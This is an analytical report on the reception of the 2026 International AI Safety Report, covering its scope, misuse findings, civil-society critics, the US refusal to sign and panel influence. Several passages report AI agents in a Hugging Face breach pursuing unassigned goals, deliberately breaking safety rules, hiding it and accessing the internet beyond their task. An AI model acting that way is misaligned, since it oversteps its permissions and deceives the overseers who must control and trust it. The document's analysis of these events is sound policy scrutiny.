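Bengio and colleagues say the change followed extensive consultation, and they give two reasons for it. First, they argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, because the evidence dilemma is most acute there. Second, the United Nations was setting up its own scientific panel on AI, and they wanted to complement its work on the technology's broader effects.

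The first reason is valid but incomplete. If researchers already agree that hiring software can discriminate, a hundred experts may add much more by sorting good evidence from bad on biological uplift than by repeating that point. But governments also have to divide money and attention among risks, and a review that leaves out well-established harms cannot help them weigh those harms against others.

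The second reason relied on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had not yet published anything. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five months after the 2026 edition. The *Preliminary Report* covers much of what the 2026 edition left out, since its seven domains include environmental implications, human rights and child safety.

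The report's narrower focus attracted little comment. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* pointed out that the January 2025 edition covered discrimination in more detail. The 2026 edition mentions it briefly, citing an argument that technical fixes could "potentially distract from" deeper problems such as systematic bias. The 2025 edition called a participatory approach essential for reducing bias, but according to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition mentions participation only as a benefit of open models.

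Critics of the wider safety debate would call the change a mistake, though Computer Weekly did not. They would argue that a focus on the frontier favours speculative misuse over documented harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares the risks developers and researchers anticipate with harms recorded in the news, offers some support for this view. Discrimination and toxic output made up 27% of the recorded harms, slightly more than the 24% from unsafe or failing systems.

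Its figures offer less support for another of the dropped subjects, because socioeconomic and environmental harms together came to only 4%. News reports are a poor guide to either, though, because they cover a chatbot that insults someone, but a data centre's water use or a slightly biased screening tool may never be reported as an incident.

### How speculative are the misuse findings?

The 2026 edition's first misuse section covers fraud and non-consensual sexual images, both of which are already harming people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. The vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. The section on cyberattacks also draws on real incidents. The criticism that the report is speculative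 applies best to its biological finding, which rests on tests alone.

Bengio and colleagues do not use "emerging" to mean speculative either, since they point out that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm.

A complaint about emphasis is better supported. The section on fraud and intimate images is five pages long, while the other three misuse sections are seven pages each. The edition's opening list of key developments has one item on biological weapons and one on cyberattacks, but none on fraud or intimate images. Yet AI-generated content had become harder to distinguish from real content during the year, and in one study listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. The executive summary gives a fairer picture, because it lists scams and intimate images first among the misuse risks.

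These crimes are common, but the evidence on them is thin. The section's key points cite "studies" for the figure that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but the text below credits it to one study. The figure also doesn't measure how many people the videos hurt. Bengio and colleagues say good data is lacking partly because embarrassment and fear keep victims from reporting these crimes. If high uncertainty is a reason for the report to study a subject, it was a reason to give this one more space.

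### Who counts as misusing AI?

Some critics also object to the usual picture of who misuses AI. The report focuses mostly on criminals, political manipulators and hackers linked to states, while Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) focus on armed forces in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that a fixation on "hypothetical" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of military AI used for surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes can kill civilians. Their paper predates the report's first full edition and does not address the report, so its criticism is indirect.

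Their argument depends on the personal information that companies collect from the web or buy from data brokers to train commercial models. The same information can help an army or intelligence service find people. Limiting computing power or the release of weights would not solve this, because attackers can extract training data just by querying a model. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

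These critics acknowledge that the best-known systems they cite, from the war in Gaza, were not general-purpose models. For general-purpose models they relied largely on proposals and sales pitches, so their case was somewhat speculative in 2024. Even so, none of the four misuse sections in the 2026 edition is devoted to military targeting or state surveillance. The edition also has no section on privacy, so it has no obvious place to discuss what happens to the personal data in models.

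Calling something misuse puts the blame on the user. That is fair when a thief clones a voice with a tool made for recording audiobooks. It makes less sense for a nudify app, because someone who makes a fake nude with one is using it as its maker intended.

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that treating risk as a property of the model makes managing it a job for AI companies and technical experts, and pushes aside questions about rights and remedies for victims. One of their examples is a June 2026 dispute over possible misuse, in which the US government feared that a jailbreak could unlock a new Anthropic model's offensive cyber capabilities. The government issued an export control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials gave no clear process or standard of evidence and later lifted the restrictions, yet the discussion was mostly about capabilities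 and thresholds. Domino and Weedon criticise lists of AI risks in general, and the report's division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks is one such list.

### The UN panel and its critics

The 2026 edition left the broader subjects partly to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel nevertheless chose a frontier subject for its first thematic brief, in September 2026: the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described neglect of basic cybersecurity as part of the "immediate lesson". The panel was more worried that the way developers now train agents can leave the agents with goals that nobody gave them and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it.

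Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that order of importance. They argue that people gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They accuse the panel of presenting a company's failure as a technical mystery that needs a technical solution. They also object to the language of the panel's brief, which notes that words such as "cheat" and "try" do not imply a human-like mind but later describes agents as willingly risking their own reward for the benefit of the group.

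Tucker and colleagues want more emphasis on legal liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. The brief discusses liability but raises difficult questions, such as what counts as reasonable care and what happens when a firm cannot cover the losses. Tucker and colleagues reply that companies' liability for misbehaviour is already reason enough to act, without relying on contested forecasts of catastrophe.

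Domino and Weedon's case is stronger because, as their article notes, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was accessing the internet, about two months before the company disclosed the breach. A system safety engineer would want to know who heard about this and why the experiment continued.

But a company can be at fault and still have a technical problem to solve. When an aircraft crashes because of metal fatigue, a court can hold the airline liable, but engineers still have to find out why the metal cracked. Liability would give OpenAI a reason to change how it trains agents, but someone would still have to work out how. Tucker and colleagues also give the panel too little credit. The panel concedes the security failures in its press release, and the brief's note on language attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate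 choices".

Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the UN panel's preliminary report in July, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel defines them as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or people. Salvaggio thinks this wording reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk, but praises the preliminary report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

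Both articles are about the UN panel, which shares a chair with the International AI Safety Report but has its own members and mandate, so they are not criticism of the report. Their argument applies best to the report's findings on malfunctions, the category that includes the Hugging Face breach. Dobbe made a similar point about the phrase "unintended harm" in the January 2025 edition. He argued that once developers know about a fault, they can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it.

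The argument applies less well to misuse, because findings about fraudsters and state-backed hackers do not obscure who is responsible. They are less informative about what a developer owes the victims of misuse it could have foreseen. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it can hardly settle that question, and courts may do so first. CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports on 38 federal lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States. The plaintiffs, including the government of British Columbia, accuse the company of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

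### What civil society groups have said

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and Mozilla do not appear to have published any statement on the report, although the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the draft 2026 edition. Their views on its subject matter are easier to find, and they do not all agree.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, is the most sceptical about frontier risks. In press comments collected by the institute, Khlaaf called the story of rogue AI at Hugging Face a distraction and blamed "a task with poor parameters" and an insecure test environment. In April 2026 Khlaaf pointed out that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates for its Mythos model and no comparison with existing security tools, and in June called the announcement "a marketing post". It was fair to ask for the missing data, but the UK AI Security Institute's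 tests later weakened the suspicion of hype by showing that Mythos could complete long simulated attacks.

In December 2024, Mozilla made a fuller case for attention to present harms in its account of a meeting with Columbia University the month before. Participants worried that safety discussions could become too abstract and overlook the people AI harms, with examples ranging from "automated inequality in public benefits systems to algorithmic warfare". They wanted safety frameworks to put human and environmental welfare ahead of reducing companies' risks. François, Péran and Bdeir (2025) later published the proceedings, which include a research agenda. Khlaaf, Weedon, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor took part in the meeting, so at least two of the 2026 edition's writers had heard the argument before the report narrowed its scope.

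Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, has since observed in *Mozilla President* (2026) that much of the public conversation is about what AI can do. He thinks it is more important to ask who controls the infrastructure behind it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has asked for more attention to safety. In February 2025 it complained that the Paris summit's agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). That August it proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including the question of who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Dobbe raises a similar question about who chose the report's list of risks.

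Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that risks may take different forms in different countries. They estimate that fewer than 10% of people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, so evidence from heavy users elsewhere may be a poor guide there. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), by Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, responds to the UN panel's brief and presents it as a scientific warning with lessons for human rights. The commission evidently sees no need to choose between rights and frontier risks.

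Other groups want to halt frontier development, at least temporarily. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand that people could support because of present harms, future harms or both.

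## How have governments received the report?

Governments commissioned the report and are its intended readers. Most of them have praised it in general terms without commenting on its findings on misuse. The exception is the United States, which supported the January 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition and gave no reason. Nobody has shown that it objected to the findings on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

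### Nominating, backing and accepting

A government can nominate an adviser, back the report in public, or accept a particular finding, for example by relying on it in a threat assessment. It can do the first two without the third, just as a health ministry might choose a doctor to review a drug trial, praise the trial when it comes out, and still refuse to approve the drug.

Nominating an adviser to the report's panel commits a government to very little. The British government's July 2025 list of panel members includes many officials, but Japan nominated a Sony executive and Spain nominated the director of a research institute. Britain expected all panel members to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which goes further than giving technical feedback. Yet the January 2025 edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it.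 In the 2026 edition, the wording became "does not necessarily represent".

Publicity for the report has used the vaguer word "backed". In November 2025 the Chair's office described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", according to PR Newswire. In February 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* described it as backed by an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. The second wording is more accurate, since a panel of nominees is not a group of governments, but it hides the American departure. The number of countries had fallen from 30 to 29, but the UN, the EU and the OECD bring the total to 32.

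In *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), the British government called the report "mandated by more than 30 countries", including China and the United States. The mandate came from the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to commission the report before there were any findings for them to accept.

According to the same announcement, the AI report was inspired by the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a government that has approved one cannot easily disown its wording later. The AI report has no such step. Under its principles and procedures, contributors should work towards consensus and may record dissenting views, but the independent writers decide on the text.

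### The American refusal

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the January 2025 edition. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, so the work was done under Joe Biden.

Two weeks later, in a speech at the summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than AI safety.

The Trump administration initially stayed on the panel. The British list from July 2025, five months after the speech, names a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The administration's tone hardened in September, when, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States told the UN Security Council that it opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at an AI safety event alongside that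 month's UN meetings, although China's and Canada's AI safety institutes took part.

In November, the Second Key Update still counted 30 countries on the panel. This suggests that the United States left between then and February, unless the update reused outdated wording.

The United States' refusal to sign the report became public on 3 February 2026, the day the new edition came out. Bengio confirmed it to TIME, saying the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one (Booth, 2026, *U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report*). The Department of Commerce did not respond to TIME's questions. It isn't clear what signing would have involved, because the published edition only lists the countries and organisations that nominated someone. The United States is the only one of the 30 countries on the July 2025 list that is missing from the published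 edition's list.

### Objection or withdrawal?

Booth left open whether the administration disliked the report's content or was retreating from international agreements in general. There is more evidence for a general retreat, as the United States left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a useful comparison. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with the United States. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews's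 *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel had not yet published anything, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its findings.

American officials kept to this position. In June, *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) quoted Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

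But the retreat has been selective. The United States sent an official to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Technical cooperation also continued. Ten days after the 2026 edition came out, NIST, the standards institute within the Department of Commerce, announced that an international network of AI testing bodies had identified areas of consensus on automated tests (cited in Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has dropped "safety" from its name.

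The main evidence that the United States objected to the report's content is its comments on the drafts, but panel members are expected to comment, so these show only that someone in Washington had read the text. There is also evidence that it did not object to the findings on cyberattacks. In June 2026, American security agencies joined the Five Eyes warning about AI, which was more urgent than anything in the 2026 edition. The government probably would not have joined if it had found the edition's cyber findings alarmist, though officials may have changed their minds after Anthropic announced its Mythos models in April. The warning was about cybersecurity, so it doesn't show what Washington thought of the biological finding.

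The administration may instead have disliked the report's emphasis. Vance and Helberg both wanted to discuss opportunities, and the 2026 executive summary has one short paragraph on the benefits of AI. A more cautious sentence about biological weapons would not have satisfied a government with that complaint.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Would suggest an objection to the content | Would suggest a general withdrawal |
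|---|---|---|
| American comments on the drafts | They asked for changes that the writers refused | They were mostly technical, and the writers accepted them |
| Date of the decision | After officials had read the final wording | Before the final draft existed |
| Who decided | The specialists who had reviewed the drafts | Officials who had no part in the review |
| The next edition | The United States returns if disputed passages change | It stays away whatever the text |

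The Department of Commerce's comments would be the most useful evidence. If the department had sent 40 comments and the writers had accepted 38, a serious dispute over wording would be unlikely. For now, general withdrawal explains more of what the United States did before and after February 2026, but this explanation remains an inference.

Booth called the refusal largely symbolic. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the 2026 edition, and American AI companies reviewed it. However, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no longer has a panel member to promote the findings. Other governments have also become less interested in safety. According to Lawfare, the G7 group of wealthy democracies has scaled back its safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity.

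### What the ministers wrote

Britain has the closest ties to the report. It commissioned Bengio and owns the copyright. In January 2025 it promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and it was still providing it a year later. The British government publishes the report under the label "Independent report", but *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) calls it a "U.K. government report".

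Britain also declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while it was paying for the report's secretariat. A government can evidently refuse to sign a diplomatic statement and still support the science, so the American refusal is only weak evidence that the United States rejects the science.

Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the British and French ministers who wrote the foreword to the January 2025 edition, insisted that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, called the report "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" and wrote mostly about trust, adoption and growth.

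The other 2026 foreword is by Ashwini Vaishnaw, minister for electronics and information technology in India, which was about to host the next summit. Vaishnaw links safety to inclusion and to institutions' readiness for AI. He calls for fair access to data and computing power and for "responsible openness" of AI models. These priorities make sense for a country where many organisations could build on models that others release, but they are in tension with some of the report's concerns about misuse of open-weight models.

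Vaishnaw praises tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to add protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He also says the edition covers concentration of power, though it has no section on the subject.

None of these ministers mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their forewords are good evidence that Britain, France and India valued a shared scientific assessment, but no evidence that any of them had accepted a particular finding on misuse.

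The report's place at the summits also doesn't show that any government accepted its findings. The report originated at the Bletchley summit, and an edition came out before each of the next three summits. Narayan wrote that the 2026 edition would be "showcased" in India, and the Chair's office expected it to "inform discussions" there. Bengio seemed aware that governments might not accept the findings when he told Transformer on the day of publication that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

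### China and the Wuzhen paper

China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the first full edition and is still among the countries listed in 2026. It did not contribute a foreword to either edition.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a paper published in China in November 2026, used the report's findings on misuse. It came from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and is not a government document, though it is easy to mistake for one. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), its founders in 2022 were the mobile industry's global trade body, two Chinese national internet agencies, Alibaba, Tencent and a Chinese laboratory. The organisation released the paper at its annual summit in Wuzhen, as the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕*. China's premier, Li Qiang,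 spoke at the opening ceremony, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision of open, inclusive AI* (2026).

The Chinese state therefore supports the host, but Qiao and colleagues state that the paper does not represent the position of any country. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the paper, and its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh also informally reviewed the report's 2026 edition, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, another contributor to the paper, led one of the edition's chapters. Because the paper is partly the work of people who already knew the report well, it is only weak evidence of how outsiders received the report.

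Qiao and colleagues cite the 2026 edition's cyber section for the claim that attackers use generative AI to expand automated attacks and make them faster, larger and more complex. They also cite the edition's finding that AI can help at several stages of an attack. Their passage about expanding attacks omits the edition's caveat that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks remains uncertain. They do add a newer finding from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target on their own.

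For biological weapons, Qiao and colleagues turn to another source, without explaining why they preferred it. This is an April 2026 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The signatories warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Their warning is firmer than the 2026 edition's verdict of "substantial uncertainty", and it came two months after the Boston trial had found little sign that AI helped novices complete the core laboratory work.

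They also sort the risks differently. Their category of misuse and crime, which they rank among the most pressing, covers fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge. But they discuss the biological warning alongside catastrophic risks, for which they find limited real-world evidence. Their urgency about misuse therefore comes mainly from fraud and cyberattacks, for which the 2026 edition also has the best evidence of actual harm.

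Their footnotes wrongly name the Expert Advisory Panel, which only gives feedback, as the report's author. This makes the findings look like the joint conclusions of 29 governments' nominees, but China, Britain and the others have not agreed to any such conclusions.

The World Internet Conference plans to publish a paper like this every year. Governments will then have at least three regular assessments of frontier risks to choose from, including the UN panel's reports. The UN panel has the strongest claim to speak for the world, since 117 countries voted to appoint its members.

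### Official uses of the misuse findings

Australia has come closer than Britain or India to repeating a finding on misuse. In its summary of the 2026 edition, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says evidence of real harm from AI is increasing, and gives cyberattacks as its example of malicious use. The summary does not mention biological weapons.

The department attributes all this to the report, so it is passing on the finding rather than adopting it as Australian policy. But it adds a mild recommendation of its own, saying that the uncertain future "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks properly.

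The EU supports having a scientific assessment, whoever provides it. It nominated an adviser from its AI Office, and Brookings reports that its representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline at the Geneva meeting in July 2026. The EU's main AI law dates from 2024, before the report's first full edition, so that edition cannot have shaped the law's original text.

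Official risk classifications also differ from the report's. Qiao and colleagues list the report's three categories as one of several schemes. The EU's law sorts applications by level of risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, divides risks into those within the technology itself, those that arise in its use, and those that follow indirectly. Officials can still use a finding on cyberattacks without adopting the report's categories.

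Official warnings that resemble the report do not necessarily draw on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre largely agrees with the 2026 edition about how AI has changed cyberattacks, but the agency handles incidents and employs its own analysts, so it might have reached the same view without the report. A citation would be better evidence of influence, and a policy change that officials attributed to a particular finding would be better still.

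Governments could also supply some of the data on misuse that the report lacks, starting with counts of AI-assisted fraud and hacking cases in their own countries. This could help them reach firmer conclusions about those kinds of misuse. But Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

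## Did the nominated advisers or the choice of sources shape the verdicts?

Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and AI companies supply much of the evidence on misuse, so either the panel or the companies could have skewed the findings. There is little sign that the panel softened them, but outsiders cannot rule this out while the review comments remain private. The companies' influence is easier to trace because the reference list marks their publications with an asterisk. Some of the 2026 edition's most worrying findings rely entirely on these publications.

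### From first draft to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, contains the basic rules. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the full set of reviewers comments on a combined draft. The secretariat then collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair settles any remaining disputes, and panel members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

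The right to print a dissent formally covered only the interim and January 2025 editions. The rules were due for review before any later edition, but the UK government's page about the second full edition still referred readers to them.

Panel members can therefore influence the text without controlling it. Official descriptions have both overstated and understated this influence. In a 2024 press release, the UK government promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". It later stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition. It could accurately have said that they had no control, but 14 companies and the nominees of 30 governments could comment on that edition, and Bengio thanked the companies and civil society groups for making it more comprehensive.

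The 2026 edition adds to the confusion about the panel's role. Bengio and colleagues limit the panel to "technical feedback only" on one page, but in the introduction they count it as part of a "writing team" of over 100 people, and their recommended citation lists all 32 panel members among the authors. This may be why the paper released at Wuzhen in November 2026 named the panel as the author.

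The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN, although people often say that thirty countries are behind the report.

### Approval by governments and agreement among scientists

The AI report has no equivalent of the sessions at which governments approve the summaries of the climate panel (IPCC) line by line. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend those sessions and can resist changes that contradict the chapters.

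Suppose a draft sentence stated that AI has made biological weapons easier to build, and one government thought this too strong. At an IPCC session, its delegates could hold up the sentence until everyone agreed to "may have made". On the AI report, the government's nominee could only send a comment, which Bengio could reject. The nominee could then ask for a footnote.

Researchers disagree about how much caution the IPCC's process causes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar process run by a large machine-learning conference, is broadly positive, finding that the IPCC presents the consensus in a form policymakers can use without compromising the science. It also acknowledges a 2007 critique by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, who argued that the search for consensus can push extreme possibilities out of view. In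 one of their examples, the IPCC had projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but those figures left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists could not yet model well.

Governments did not need to weaken anything for that to happen, since the scientists themselves had no agreed number to offer. Removing line-by-line approval therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the 2026 edition may have a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI's capabilities, but their section on biological weapons does not estimate how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill. They had good reason to leave this out, because specialists' estimates of such risks vary enormously. Still, a policymaker who reads "substantial uncertainty" cannot tell whether it means one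 chance in a hundred or one in a million.

Others have proposed arrangements that give more influence than a right to comment but less than a veto. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance independence with political legitimacy. This resembles the right of dissent in the International AI Safety Report's own rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a recommendation by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that the UN panel involve policymakers as the IPCC does.

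The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, wanted a separate report on advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists, because it could work faster and in more technical depth than a UN process. The argument for speed is especially strong for findings on misuse, since some of the 2026 edition's statements about cyberattacks went out of date within months. The IPCC, by comparison, has completed six full assessments in 37 years. The drawback of a report led by independent scientists is that governments have less of a stake in the result.

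### Looking for signs of softening

If governments' nominees had softened the findings, the editions should show some trace of it, perhaps in how each one treats disagreement among its contributors.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| **Contributors' own account** | They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | The same words | They "differ on some points" |
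| **Section for panel members' dissent** | Yes, used by one member | None | None |
| **Companies that reviewed the draft** | None | 14 | 18 |

The interim edition was the most open about disagreement, and Computer Weekly covered it under the headline *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. In the section on biology, Bengio reported that experts disagreed about how much more AI could help with practical laboratory problems than an internet search could. Specialists were still arguing about this in 2026.

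Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland was the only panel member to record a dissent. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on society, but he did not object to any particular finding on misuse. So at least one nominee wanted a milder text and did not fully get it. Bengio printed his objection at the back, and the edition's conclusion still appealed to the precautionary principle and an "urgent need" to address the risks.

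The later editions have no such section. This may be because nobody had a serious objection left, or because some nominees preferred not to disagree in public. The reports have also become vaguer about the contributors' own differences. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues mostly present disputes as differences between outside experts, with phrases such as "some experts argue", so readers cannot tell how far the contributors themselves disagree.

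The report's wording changed more with the evidence than with the panel's membership, which suggests that the panel did not strongly restrain it. The same 30 countries had nominees on the panel in May 2024 and January 2025, yet over those eight months the biological finding went from "no strong evidence" to "growing evidence", mainly because of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. The United States left before the 2026 edition, but the verdict on actual biological risk stayed about as doubtful as before. The wording could still have been stronger at each stage without the panel.

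Political softening also tends to show up in summaries, because those are what ministers and journalists read. Here the summaries are sometimes bolder than the chapters. Examples are the First Key Update's key points on biological threats and the 2026 executive summary's 77% figure, both of which a diplomat who wanted a reassuring summary would have changed.

### Do the hedges follow the evidence or the politics?

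The 2026 edition gives reasons that anyone can check for most of its important hedges, such as the difficulty of telling a rise in cyberattacks from an improvement in detection, or the material barriers to making a biological weapon. Nothing suggests that governments took opposing sides on these points.

Open-weight models are a better test, because governments do disagree about them. India's minister, for example, used his foreword to ask for "responsible openness". The chapter on these models warns against releasing them without evaluating the risks, which comes close to a policy recommendation. If the writers had been avoiding arguments between states, this chapter should have been among the most cautiously worded.

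The best candidate for diplomatic softening is in the cyber section, where Bengio and colleagues do not name the state behind any attack. They attribute the intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 to "a threat actor", although Anthropic blamed Chinese state-backed spies. China has a nominee on the panel, so a critic could reasonably suspect that they were avoiding offence. But they also leave Anthropic's name out of the sentence about the intrusion, and a scientific review cannot check who employs a hacker. The omission does not weaken the finding on misuse, since they still include the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

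Some of the report's cautious wording has both scientific and political causes. Bengio and colleagues explain that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns how states use AI. A nominee's government may therefore hold evidence that would reduce the uncertainty, and the text will stay vague even if the nominee never asks for milder wording. Legal limits on realistic experiments have a similar effect.

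Nobody can settle the question from the published editions alone. The 2024 rules call for a process that is "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality, but they do not require anyone to publish the review comments, and nobody appears to have published them. The IPCC releases its reviewers' comments with the writers' replies. Without the equivalent for the AI report, outsiders cannot know whether a nominee or a company asked for a weaker sentence on biological weapons, or how the writers answered. The combined draft would be just as useful, because if it had the same verdict as the final text, the reviewers could hardly have softened it. But even a complete archive would not show whether a writer had toned down a sentence in advance to avoid an argument.

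### Sceptics and worriers among the writers

Disagreement among the writers could have produced cautious wording even without government influence. Some well-known sceptics about AI risk have worked on the report from early on. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper have been in the writing group since the interim edition, and Sayash Kapoor joined for the January 2025 edition. All three co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor, has been a Senior Adviser to all three editions.

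In the 2026 biological section, Bengio and colleagues cite the sceptical review as evidence that practical barriers still hinder novices, and to support their statement that nobody knows how much chat interfaces add to the risk from biological tools. They also cite it when they discount the early experiments that found no significant uplift, so they use the review against reassuring claims as well as alarming ones.

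People with the opposite worry were also involved. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was in the 2026 writing group. He co-wrote a 2024 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite for the view that AI makes biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does. Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, who helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, reviewed the draft informally. Scientific assessments normally cite their own contributors, since the people who know a small field best have usually published in it, but this means that the field's disputes take place inside the assessment process.

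A sceptic and someone worried about misuse might well compromise on the sentence "substantial uncertainty remains". That would have softened the finding only if the evidence supported a stronger conclusion. The later Boston laboratory trial, an outside check, could not establish from its results on the core tasks whether AI helped novices, so the wording was accurate on that question at least.

According to its disclaimer, the edition does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, so critics' participation does not mean that they endorse the result. Kapoor's name on the list also does not show that the writers accepted his arguments, because the edition does not identify who wrote which section.

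### What the asterisks show

The writers also choose what to cite. An asterisk in the 2026 reference list marks a paper that a for-profit AI company published, or one with more than half its authors at such a company. The interim edition's rule counted authors' employers only for preprints and set the threshold at half or more.

In the 2026 cyber section, 32 of the 92 distinct references (35%) have the asterisk that marks company sources, as do 18 of 81 (22%) in the section on biological and chemical weapons. In the interim edition, the figures were 6 of 20 for cyberattacks (30%) and 3 of 29 for biology (10%). The share of company sources in the biological section thus roughly doubled as the verdict there grew more serious, though the interim numbers are small.

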